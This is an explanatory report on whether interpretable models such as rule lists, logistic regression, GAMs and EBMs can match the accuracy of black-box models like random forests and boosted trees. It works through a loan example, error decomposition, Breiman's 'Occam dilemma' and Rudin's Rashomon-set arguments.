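# Can interpretable models match black-box models in accuracy, especially on small datasets?

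## What white-box, gray-box and black-box models are

A prediction model is a rule that uses what is known about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a tumour is malignant or what a house will sell for. In machine learning, a program works out the rule from past cases with known outcomes. Some rules fit on an index card, and researchers call these white-box, transparent or interpretable models. Others contain thousands or millions of numbers, and researchers call these black-box models because nobody can trace how they produce a particular answer. Many researchers also believe that white-box models predict less accurately. If they are right, a bank or hospital that wants to give reasons for its decisions has to accept more mistakes.

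### One loan application, five models

A hypothetical lender has records of past loans. Each record lists the borrower's yearly income, existing debt, missed payments in the past two years, years in the current job, the size of the loan and whether the borrower defaulted. Data like this, with one row per case and one column per input, is called tabular data. A new applicant earns $40,000 a year, owes $24,000, has missed two payments, has been in the job for one year and wants to borrow $10,000.

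A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, which the lender reads from the top until one applies. If the applicant missed three or more payments, predict default. Otherwise, if debt exceeds half of income and the job is less than two years old, predict default. Otherwise, predict repayment. This applicant meets the second rule's conditions, so the prediction is default. A small decision tree works similarly, except that its questions branch.

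Logistic regression multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. With money in thousands of dollars, the formula might be:

score = −1.5 + 0.8 × missed payments + 0.05 × debt − 0.03 × income − 0.1 × years in job + 0.04 × loan

This applicant's score is 0.4, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts to a 60% chance of default. A loan officer can redo the sum with a calculator and see that one more missed payment would add 0.8 to the score, which multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2. A linear model is called "sparse" if it uses only a few inputs and the other weights are zero.

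A random forest is a collection of decision trees, often several hundred, each grown on a different random resample of the past loans. The forest averages their outputs: if 310 of 500 trees output "default", the estimate is 62%. Gradient-boosted trees also combine many trees, but the algorithm grows them in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost and LightGBM are two common programs for this. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear function between layers. Even a small network, with two layers of 64 units, would have about 4,600 learned numbers for this five-input task. Larger networks can need millions of multiplications for a single prediction, and the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* says humans have "no chance" of following the exact path.

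The regression's 60% and the forest's 62% would probably lead to the same decision, but the lender can show the applicant the whole calculation only with the regression.

### Degrees of readability

A white-box model, such as the rule list or the regression above, turns inputs into a prediction by a rule that a person can read in full. A black-box model, such as the forest, the boosted trees or the network, is too complicated for a person to follow from input to prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also applies "black box" to models that a company keeps secret. Its main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A secret model may be simple, so this report uses the term only for models that are too complicated to follow.

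How easy a model is to read depends on its size as well as its family. The same algorithm can grow a tree with eight leaves, which is easy to read, or one with eight thousand, which is not. According to *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), it is a convention to treat trees and linear regression as transparent and forests and deep networks as opaque. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, uses a finer scale from earlier literature. A model is *simulatable* if a person can understand all of it and work out its output by hand. It is *decomposable* if a person can understand each part separately. It is *algorithmically transparent* if its procedure is open to scrutiny, even without a compact formula to read. The paper's example of algorithmic transparency is k-nearest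 neighbours, which predicts from the most similar stored cases.

The hardest family to place is the generalized additive model, or GAM. It replaces each "weight times input" in the regression with a learned curve:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₅(x₅)

Here β₀ is a constant, each f is the curve for one input, and g is a fixed function that adapts the sum to the task, such as one that converts a probability to a score. The lender would look at five plots. The plot for debt might be flat up to $20,000 and steep after that, a shape that a single weight cannot produce. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves and a limited number of two-input terms by boosting small trees.

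Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, who released the first EBM software at Microsoft, call the EBM a "glassbox" model in *InterpretML* (2019). A research summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website describes modern GAMs as "fully interpretable". Others are more cautious. Billa and colleagues class EBMs as decomposable, but small trees as simulatable. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) counts a GAM as simulatable only if a human can understand its variables and their interactions. *Methods Overview* would reserve "entirely interpretable" for very sparse regressions and very short trees, "if at all". Bassan (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, proved that some kinds of explanation are hard to compute for some GAMs, under standard assumptions of complexity theory.

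This report counts EBMs as transparent, as their developers do. That is generous for an EBM with forty curves and a dozen interaction terms, and even when such a model matches a black box in accuracy, a rule list might not.

### What people mean by "gray-box"

Engineers traditionally use the color of the box to describe where a model came from. Boos, Mälzer and colleagues describe this older usage in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*. An engineer derives a white-box model, such as Hooke's law for springs, from theory. A black-box model is a general-purpose form that the engineer fits to measurements, so even linear regression can be a black box. In a gray-box model, theory fixes part of the form and data supply the rest. For example, an engineer might write down the equations for heat flow through a building and estimate the insulation values from thermometer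 readings.

In machine learning, "gray-box" usually means a combination of transparent and opaque models. *Grey-Box Model* (Sengupta, Grau and colleagues, 2016) used the term for a white box trained with guidance from a more accurate black box. Pintelas, Livieris and Pintelas (2020), in *A Grey-Box Ensemble Model Exploiting Black-Box Accuracy and White-Box Intrinsic Interpretability*, built one for datasets with few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They train a black box on the labelled examples, use it to label the others, add its most confident predictions to the training data and repeat. They then train a white box on the enlarged set to make the final predictions.

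Other combinations keep the opaque part in use. Vernon, Masuyama and Nojima (2024) use a white box for easy cases and a black box for hard ones, so the black box would decide a borderline loan application, where the applicant might most want a reason. In *Greybox XAI* (2022), an opaque network divides an image into parts, and a logistic regression then classifies the image from them. Yue (2024), in *A Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution*, also describes "deep gray-box" models, which combine the engineers' and machine-learning senses of the term by joining a neural network to a model based on a scientific theory.

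*Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction* (Ghasemi, Hashtarkhani and colleagues, 2024) uses "gray-box" more loosely, for any model that balances accuracy and explainability, however it is built. Boos and colleagues complain that the term has no clear definition. They propose a remedy that classes a decision tree as a "data-grey" model, whereas Pintelas and colleagues call a simple decision tree the most common example of a white box.

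In this report, a "gray-box" model is one that combines a transparent part with an opaque part, one that learned from an opaque model, or one whose form is only partly set by theory. A white box trained on a black box's labels, like the one Pintelas and colleagues built, can be fully readable, but it counts as gray because a person cannot follow how the black box arrived at those labels. Moderate transparency alone does not make a model gray, so an EBM is not gray.

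### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

A lender that prefers the random forest can still offer reasons, called post-hoc explanations, by applying a separate method to the trained forest. One method is to train a small tree, called a surrogate model, to copy the forest's predictions. LIME, a popular technique, builds a surrogate for one applicant's prediction. It generates slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, records the forest's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs. SHAP, another popular technique, uses a formula from game theory to split a prediction into contributions from each input.

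Rudin objects that such explanations cannot be entirely faithful. If a surrogate reproduced the black box perfectly, the lender could use the surrogate instead. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it misstates the black box's prediction in one case in ten, and the lender may not know which. A surrogate can also match the black box's predictions while relying on different inputs. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She argues that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

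Her objection is strongest against surrogates and methods like LIME and SHAP. It applies less to counterfactual explanations, such as "with no missed payments, the forest would have predicted repayment", because they come from running the forest itself on the altered application. *Methods Overview* calls such statements faithful to the model. This one is true, but it covers only one change to one application and does not explain the rest of the forest's rule.

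A white-box model is its own explanation. A surrogate, such as a small tree that the lender keeps alongside the forest to explain the forest's decisions, is a post-hoc explanation and only approximately true. If the lender replaces the forest with the tree, the tree becomes a gray-box model in the sense above, and reading it gives the exact reason for each decision.

### Keeping score

Any of these models can seem more accurate than it is if the lender tests it on the loans it was trained on. A tree that keeps splitting until every past loan has its own leaf will get nearly all of them right because it has memorised them. This is called overfitting. Rudzicz describes its usual symptom in *Bias-variance tradeoff & learning curves*: as the model gets more complex, error on the training data falls while error on held-out data rises. So researchers fit the model on a training set and score it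 on a separate test set. In cross-validation, they repeat this with different parts of the data held out. Billa and colleagues, for example, split the data into four parts, train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. This is especially useful for small datasets, where a single test set may hold only a few dozen cases.

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right, and it can mislead when one outcome is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test loans default. A model that predicts repayment for every loan is 90% accurate but useless for finding defaults. Another model flags 120 loans as defaults, and 60 of them do default. It makes 60 false alarms and misses 40 defaults, so it is also 90% accurate.

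The F1 score distinguishes the two models. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged loans that default and recall is the share of defaults that the model flags. The second model has a precision of 60/120 = 0.5 and a recall of 60/100 = 0.6, so its F1 score is 0.55. The first model flags none of the defaults, so its score is 0.

Accuracy and F1 depend on the cutoff the lender sets between "default" and "repay", but AUC (area under the curve) does not. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

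The accuracy gap is the best black-box model's score minus the best transparent model's score on the same data, using whichever measure the researchers choose. If boosted trees reach an AUC of 0.81 and the best transparent model reaches 0.79, the gap is 0.02. A negative gap means the transparent model scored higher.

### Two sources of avoidable error

No model predicts loans perfectly, because some careful borrowers lose their jobs. This noise puts a floor under everyone's error. What a better model can reduce is the excess above the floor, and Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split that excess in two. Write R for a model's expected error on new cases, f\* for the best possible predictor, f_F for the best model within some family F (all logistic regressions, say), and f_n for the model that the lender actually gets by fitting that family to n examples. Then,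 on average over the possible training samples:

R(f_n) − R(f\*) = [R(f_F) − R(f\*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which remains however much data there is when a model family cannot express the true pattern. Suppose very small and very large loans are risky and medium ones are safe. The logistic regression above has a single weight for loan size, so its score can only rise or only fall as loans get bigger. A forest can express the lower risk of medium loans.

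The second bracket is the estimation error, the extra error from fitting to a limited sample. With only 200 past loans, a flexible forest can fit the dip along with several bumps that appear in the sample by chance. The less flexible regression is less able to fit those bumps. Enlarging the family of models lowers approximation error and raises estimation error, while adding examples reduces only the estimation error. Penalties on complexity let the modeller choose a balance between the two errors.

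Bottou and Bousquet add a third term, optimization error, for a program that stops before it finds the best fit, and the survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same three-way split for neural networks. When examples are scarcer than computing time, they argue, this term can shrink to almost nothing. Decision trees are an awkward exception. The usual algorithms pick each split greedily, without looking ahead, and can miss the best tree of a given size even on a small table. When an ordinary tree scores badly, then, the fault may lie with the search and not with trees as a family. (The split resembles the better-known one between bias and variance, but Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance Is Not the Same as Approximation/Estimation*, show that the two are different.)

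### Three positions

People who disagree about the accuracy gap often disagree about how large the approximation error of readable models is and whether anyone can reduce it.

- **Transparency costs accuracy.** Real patterns are often too intricate for a rule that a person can read, so the most accurate model will usually be an opaque one, a trade-off that Pintelas and colleagues and Vernon and colleagues both take as their starting point.
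- **An equally accurate simple model usually exists.** Rudin calls the necessary trade-off a myth and holds that, on tables with meaningful inputs, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the data properly.
- **Better-designed transparent and gray-box models close most of the gap.** On this view older readable models did fall short, but newer designs, such as the EBM of Nori and colleagues or a white box that learns from a black one, recover most of the lost accuracy.

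## The case that transparency costs accuracy

Requiring a model to be interpretable leaves fewer models to choose from, and the best model in the smaller set can't be more accurate than the best in the full set. This logic is the firmest part of the case that transparency costs accuracy. Supporters also cite patterns that interpretable models cannot express and real datasets on which black-box models made fewer mistakes.

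### The nesting argument

Suppose the lender considers every neural network up to a certain size, and call this family H. A network with no hidden layers is a logistic regression, so H contains all the logistic regressions too. Call that readable subset H_I. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, write the consequence as:

R\*(H) ≤ R\*(H_I)

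Here R\* is the lowest expected error that any member of a family achieves. The best logistic regression is a member of H, so the best member of H does at least as well. With unlimited data and a program that always finds the best fit, the lender could not lose accuracy by choosing from the larger family.

This argument proves less than people sometimes think. The two sides of the inequality can be equal. If default risk follows a logistic regression, for example, the readable model loses no accuracy. The inequality also leaves out estimation error, which can easily make the model from the larger family less accurate when the lender has only a few hundred past loans. And the argument applies only when one family contains the other. It can't show whether a random forest is better than a logistic regression, because a forest's output moves in steps and can't exactly reproduce the regression's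 smooth curve.

### Patterns that readable models miss

The inequality becomes a real gap only if the true pattern lies outside the family of readable models. The standard small example is "exclusive or". A staircase lamp with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up. A model has to predict whether the lamp is on from the two switch positions, and all four combinations are equally common.

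Neither switch is informative alone, because the lamp is on half the time whether that switch is up or down. Logistic regression and a basic GAM add up a separate effect for each input, so the usual fitting procedure gives both switches an effect of zero, and the model predicts a 50% chance of "on" for every case. Someone could set the weights by hand so that the model outputs "on" whenever at least one switch is up, which is right in three cases out of four. No sum of separate effects gets all four right, because the scores for up-up and down-down always have the same total as the scores for up-down and down-up, so the two "on" cases cannot both score above the two "off" cases. For the same reason, the AUC is always exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance.

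A tree with four leaves is perfect. It checks the first switch, then the second. An EBM with one two-input term can also represent the pattern exactly. So the example counts against purely additive models, and not against readable models in general. Ghasemi and colleagues overstate the case when they write that white-box models can learn only linear associations. (A greedy tree-growing program may still miss the four-leaf tree, since the first split on its own does not reduce the error at all.)

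With ten switches, the trees fail too. Suppose each switch flips the lamp, so that it is on when an odd number of switches are up. If any switch is left unchecked on the way to a leaf, that leaf contains equal numbers of "on" and "off" cases, so a perfect tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. A tree with eight leaves can check at most seven switches along any path, so it is right exactly half the time. The two-input terms of an EBM do not help, because knowing the positions of any two switches reveals nothing about whether the lamp is on. The obvious rule list needs a rule for each of the 512 settings in which the lamp is on. A neural network with one layer of ten hidden units can represent the pattern exactly.

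The rule "on when an odd number of switches are up" is short and readable. If the modeller adds a column that records whether the number is odd, a tree with a single split solves the problem. But the modeller would have to suspect the answer already, which is rare with real data.

### Breiman's "Occam dilemma"

The lamp is a contrived example, and only evidence can show whether real data contain patterns like it. The best-known early evidence comes from Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who helped create CART, a standard program for growing decision trees, in 1984 and later developed random forests. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. One assumes a form for the process that generated the data, such as a linear or logistic regression. The other treats the process as unknown and judges a model by how well it predicts new cases. He put 98% of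 statisticians in the first culture and argued for the second.

Leo Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma". He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He based the grades largely on a comparison of CART trees with forests on ten datasets. For the five smaller datasets, he held out a random 10% of the rows, trained both models on the rest, and averaged the errors over 100 repetitions. The larger ones came with separate test sets.

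| Dataset | Rows (excluding any separate test set) | Single tree, error % | Forest, error % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 214 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Soybean | 683 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| DNA | 2,000 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Satellite | 4,435 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Digit | 7,291 | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Letters | 15,000 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
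| Shuttle | 43,500 | 0.062 | 0.007 |

The forest was more accurate on every dataset, including the smallest. The difference was tiny on the diabetes data, but the forest halved the error on the breast cancer and ionosphere data and cut it by nearly 90% on the shuttle data.

Breiman also reanalysed the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 inputs per patient. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression brought this down to 17.4% and a forest to 12.3%, a difference of about eight patients. A further result in the same essay complicates the picture. The forest had picked out two inputs as important, and when Breiman ran logistic regression on just one of them, its error fell to 15.7%. About a third of the gap had come from giving the regression too many inputs for 155 patients, which is estimation error, and the simpler model was the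 better one. (He had found that input with the help of a black box fitted to the same patients, so 15.7% is probably a little flattering.)

The journal printed the essay with replies from other statisticians. Bradley Efron warned that "New methods always look better than old ones", because researchers can easily pick favourable examples or spend less effort on tuning the old method. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at the company Fair, Isaac, described a counterexample he had built, a scorecard that was in effect a GAM with step-shaped curves and used 27 characteristics of each customer. On the same test data, it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that the company's method was an exception.

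Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, sides with Hoadley. She argues that by "simple" Breiman meant only linear models and CART trees. CART picks its splits greedily and can miss the best tree, so the B grade belongs to CART, not to decision trees in general. That is a fair reading of the table, which compares forests with one program from 1984. The table does not show how much of the forests' lead a better interpretable model would have recovered. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in image and language tasks, where the input nearly always determines the right answer. She disagrees with Breiman about noisy problems such as loan defaults.

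Breiman advised people to aim for accuracy first and then study the resulting model to understand it. He argued that a model that predicts badly is a poor guide to how its inputs relate to the outcome. The hepatitis regression, for instance, did not rank either of the forest's top two inputs among the most important. His essay also introduced the "Rashomon effect", which is that many different models can have about the same error. Rudin and others have since used this effect to argue against his dilemma.

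### The DARPA chart

Many people know the trade-off from a chart David Gunning used to present an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA invited proposals for the programme in 2016, aiming to create techniques that are more explainable and still perform well. The chart appears in his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (not the 2019 survey of the same title), and plots prediction accuracy against explainability. It places deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but less accurate end.

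Rudin objected in 2018 that nobody had generated the chart from data and that its axes had no units. She also asked which algorithms could have produced it, and whether it was fair to compare CART with a deep network from 2018. She added that a researcher can always produce such a curve by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse. Her last objection was that the dataset is not fixed in practice, as the chart implies. An analyst who can read a model may spot and correct errors in the data and end up with a more accurate model.

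DARPA did not present the chart as a measurement. The 2016 slides mark explainability as "notional", and Gunning and Aha call the whole chart a "notional graph" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. They cautiously support its message, writing that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability and that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable. Rudin's objection is correct, and it applies mainly to people who cite the chart as evidence, since the chart only illustrates what many researchers believed in 2016.

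Turek's later slides for DARPA, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, kept the notional chart but added a page on how explanation methods can improve performance. One such method, Guided Zoom, checks whether an image classifier bases its decision on the same kind of visual evidence as in training. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs, and by 1.4 percentage points on both dogs and aircraft. But the classifier is still a deep network, so these gains do not show that an interpretable model could match it.

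### When a readability constraint hurts and when it helps

Dziugaite and colleagues open their paper with DARPA's chart and try to replace it with something more exact. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone has judged each model in H to be interpretable or not, without looking at the training data. They treat the demand for interpretability as a requirement that the learner choose from H_I, the subset judged interpretable. With or without this requirement, the learner picks the available model with the fewest errors on the training set.

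Write E(H) for the estimation error of the model picked from H, and E(H_I) for that of the model picked from H_I. The rule then changes the final error by:

[R\*(H_I) − R\*(H)] − [E(H) − E(H_I)]

The first bracket is the extra approximation error, which is never negative, by the nesting argument. The second is the reduction in estimation error. The constraint lowers accuracy if the extra approximation error is larger than this reduction, and raises it if it is smaller.

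Whether requiring a readable model reduces accuracy can depend on the sample size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best readable model has an error of 13% and the best model of any kind has an error of 10%. With 300 past loans, estimation error might add 2 points to the readable model and 8 to the other, for totals of 15% and 18%, so requiring a readable model helps. With 100,000 loans, estimation error might add 0.1 and 0.5 points, for totals of 13.1% and 10.5%, so the requirement hurts.

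How much data is enough depends on how flexible the larger family is. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family can label in every possible way. For linear rules with five inputs, it is six. With m training examples, the estimation error is at most on the order of √(VC dimension / m), ignoring a term for bad luck in the sample. When m is far larger than the larger family's VC dimension, both families have estimation errors close to zero, and any extra approximation error in the smaller family lowers its accuracy. When m is moderate, the outcome depends on the data. A family with an enormous VC dimension can behave like a much smaller one on particular kinds of data, so a black box with many parameters will not necessarily overfit.

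Dziugaite and colleagues add a case in which the readable family, H_I, may lose even its advantage on limited samples. If some model in H makes almost no errors, a better bound applies to H, and its estimation error shrinks in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C is the family's capacity and m is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and capacities of 100 for H and 10 for H_I, the bound for H is 100/10,000, or 1%, ignoring constants. If no readable model comes close to perfect, the slower rate still applies to H_I, and its bound is √(10/10,000), or about 3%, although the family is ten times simpler. This favours black boxes on problems with little noise and an intricate pattern, like the ten switches. But these are upper limits on the error, and the actual errors may be much lower.

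A readable model can also be harder to compute. Suppose a rule flags a loan if A, B or C holds, where each is a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all be true. Even when a perfect rule of this form exists, no efficient algorithm can always find a good one, unless a widely doubted equality in complexity theory (RP = NP) holds. An efficient algorithm can learn an equivalent rule written as a long chain of three-part clauses, all of which must be true, but this version is much harder to read and requires more examples to guarantee its accuracy. With ten inputs, there are 8,000 possible clauses. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and many real tables may be easier.

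The model's developers acknowledge its limits. It treats interpretability as all or nothing and the same for every reader, and it does not cover the common practice of fitting several models and deciding which are readable only after looking at them. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) adopts the same framework and points out that a trade-off exists only when no interpretable model is among the accurate ones. The accuracy lost in that case is the "price" of interpretability.

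### Interactions among many inputs

Researchers still disagree about how often transparency reduces accuracy. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) call the trade-off "contentious" and report that even its critics tend to accept it in theory but say it seldom appears in practice.

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that most real-world functions of several variables are not sums of one-variable functions, so a GAM needs interaction terms to perform well, but the number of possible terms quickly becomes unmanageable. A table with 40 inputs has 780 pairs, 9,880 triples and 91,390 groups of four. An EBM avoids this problem by using only a limited number of pairs, so it cannot express a pattern that depends on four inputs jointly. Replacing each curve with a small neural network does not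 help, because the model still adds up separate effects. Seet and colleagues conclude that GAMs sacrifice performance for interpretability on datasets "dominated by high-order interactions".

Their paper is mainly about hardware design and includes no new measurements of how common such datasets are. They also say that GAMs remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. One reason may be that even a model flexible enough to express a pattern can lack the examples to find it. With ten switches, for instance, a table of 200 rows can show at most 200 of the 1,024 settings.

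## The case that an equally accurate simple model usually exists

Random variation in the outcomes makes an intricate pattern harder to find, as does a shortage of examples. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, uses this point to argue that for most tables of data, some simple model predicts about as well as the best complicated one. She claims that belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability has stopped many researchers from looking for such a model.

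### What Rudin claims

In 2018, Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She said she had worked on many problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and lending, and had never found a high-stakes one that needed a black box. She proposed that nobody be allowed to use a black box for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of this rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

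In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote that research has not shown interpretable models to be less accurate in general, if one counts the whole process of preparing data, fitting a model and going back to fix the problems it reveals. They accept that accuracy almost always falls when a model becomes extremely small. But their definition of "interpretable" is broad and varies by field, which makes it easier to find an interpretable model that is as accurate as a black box. By 2025 Rudin was counting any model that fits on a sheet of paper, including GAMs. She wrote that linear models were about the best she could do on her noisiest problems, and that many other problems need more complexity, "but not much more".

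In 1993 Robert Holte tested rules that use a single input and found them nearly as accurate as more elaborate classifiers on most of the datasets researchers commonly used. In 2006 David Hand called much of the progress in classification an illusion. He argued that problems benchmarks leave out, such as changes in the population after training, easily outweigh the small gains newer methods make on benchmark data.

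Rudin became convinced of this while working with Con Edison, New York's electricity company, to predict manhole fires and explosions. The records included notes typed by dispatchers and cable data from the 1880s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and boosting was no better than logistic regression. But engineers could read the regression, and they spotted errors in the data and false assumptions behind it. Rudin told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that after the team corrected these, accuracy rose well above anything the black boxes had reached. This is good evidence that readable models help people repair a dataset. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy gap, because Rudin seems to be comparing models from before and after the repairs, and a random forest trained on the repaired data might have improved too.

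### The Rashomon set

Breiman named the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Rudin's group has since given the idea an exact form. Write T(f) for the share of training cases that model f gets wrong, and f̂ for the model with the lowest such error in a family F. For a chosen margin θ:

Rashomon set = all models f in F with T(f) ≤ T(f̂) + θ

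If the lender's best tree gets 18% of past loans wrong and θ is one percentage point, every tree with an error of 19% or less is in the set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that lies in the set. If 2,000 out of 100,000 possible trees qualify, the ratio is 2%. (For models with continuous weights, volumes replace the counts.)

Rudin's informal argument is that if a great many different models are good, at least one of them is probably simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this into theorems. Take a large family F₂ and a smaller, simpler family F₁ inside it. Assume that F₁ contains at least one model whose expected error on new cases is within γ of the best in F₂. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε:

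R\*(F₂) − √[(ln|F₁| + ln(2/ε)) / 2n] ≤ T(f̂₁) ≤ R\*(F₂) + γ + √[ln(1/ε) / 2n]

Here R\*(F₂) is the lowest expected error in the large family, |F₁| is the number of simple models, f̂₁ is the simple model with the lowest training error, and n is the number of examples. If the assumption holds, the lender can search only the simple family and expect a training error close to the lowest error any complex model could achieve on new loans. Because the simple family has few models, their training errors are also fairly close to their errors on new loans.

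The guarantee is tighter with more data. With 500 simple models, 10,000 loans and 95% confidence, the training error is at most γ plus 1.2 points above the best possible error, and at most 2.2 points below it. With 200 loans, the 1.2 and 2.2 points grow to 8.7 and 15.7, which makes the guarantee too loose to be of much use.

A small dataset also makes the Rashomon set less trustworthy, since many models may tie on 200 loans by luck. Semenova and colleagues bound this effect for any model chosen before seeing the data. With 200 loans, there is at least a 63% chance that the model's error on new cases is no more than 5 percentage points above its training error. With 2,000 loans, that chance is above 99.9%.

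### Are simple models like a random draw?

The theorem depends on the assumption that a near-optimal simple model exists. Nobody can check this in advance, because it concerns errors on unseen cases. To show when it is likely to hold, Semenova and colleagues suppose that the simple family is a random draw from the large one. If 1% of the large family is near-optimal and the simple family has 500 members, the chance that none of them is near-optimal is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. For a large family of 100,000 models, they calculate that the whole guarantee holds with 99% probability after 526 draws if 1% of the family is near-optimal, or 5,156 draws if only 0.1% is.

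Semenova and colleagues admit that this example is "artificial", since nobody picks simple models at random. They use it to roughly approximate cases where simple models are spread fairly evenly among the complex ones. But simple models resemble each other, so they can all fail on the same problem. On the lamp with ten switches, every tree with eight leaves is right exactly half the time, so having 500 such trees is no better than having one.

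Semenova and colleagues' measurements are a bigger problem for the random-draw picture. On 38 public datasets, they estimated the Rashomon ratio for trees of depth seven by sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data, with a margin of 5 points. The ratios they call large were around 10⁻³⁷%. If 500 simple models were a random draw from such a family, the chance that even one was near-optimal would be about 5 × 10⁻³⁷. Yet on those same datasets, logistic regression and CART came within about 5% of forests, boosted trees and a third complex method, so luck can't explain why simple models do well. They point out that correlated inputs, or a family padded with bad models, can make the ratio artificially small, which suggests that its absolute size means little. The 5-point margin is also generous. On Breiman's breast cancer data, a forest had half the error of a single tree, a difference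 of only 3 points.

Another of their theorems assumes, instead of a random draw, that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, meaning that the two give similar outputs. It also assumes that a small change in outputs causes only a small change in error. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold several separate clusters of models, each cluster then contains a simple one. This is more believable than a random draw, but the result depends mostly on the closeness assumption. Any simple model close enough to the best complex one will be nearly as accurate, whatever the size of the Rashomon set. A large set only means that there are several such models to choose from.

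A tree may also need a very large number of steps to approximate a function closely when there are many inputs. A tree's output moves in steps, and a standard result is that N steps can approximate a smooth function of d inputs with an error that shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving that error takes twice as many steps with one input, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many with ten, and nobody could read a tree of that size. Real patterns are often easier to approximate than this general guarantee implies, but we can't tell from the theorem which ones are.

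None of the 38 datasets had both a large Rashomon ratio and clearly different scores for the five algorithms. A lender can therefore start by running a random forest, boosted trees and logistic regression, which takes little effort. If all three score about the same, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for a smaller model is probably worth the time.

### From noisy outcomes to simpler models

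In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why large Rashomon sets are common. They argue that noise in the outcomes leads, in four steps, to simpler models.

The first step in the argument is that noise in the outcomes increases the variance of a model's score. Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong, and someone then flips a fifth of the outcomes at random. The model is now wrong on 26% of cases, made up of 8% that it already had wrong and whose outcomes didn't flip, and 18% that it had right until their outcomes flipped. The variance of a right-or-wrong score is error × (1 − error), so it rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The paper proves that variance increases in this way for uniform noise, for noise that affects some groups more than others, and for mistakes near the boundary between two outcomes. It cites estimates that 8% to 38.5%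 of labels in real datasets are wrong.

Higher variance makes training error a less reliable guide to the error on new cases. They proved only that an upper limit on the difference between the two errors rises with the variance, and an upper limit can rise while the actual difference stays the same. So they also tested this on four real datasets. As they flipped more labels, the gap between training and held-out accuracy widened for trees of a fixed depth.

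Next, an analyst who sees a model overfit will usually switch to a simpler family or add a penalty on complexity. Semenova and colleagues simulated a sensible analyst by letting cross-validation choose the model's size, rather than studying real ones. As they added noise, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees and fewer trees for boosting.

The last step in the path is that when trees are allowed to grow deeper, the number of bad trees rises much faster than the number of good ones, so a family of shallow trees has a larger Rashomon ratio. The proof covers fully grown trees with yes-or-no inputs. It assumes that every leaf of every good tree gets clearly more cases right than wrong, and that there are enough uninformative inputs that no tree built from those alone is good. On 19 datasets, the ratio computed for trees or linear models also fell as the models became more complex. By the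 2019 argument, a large ratio suggests that an even simpler model may do well.

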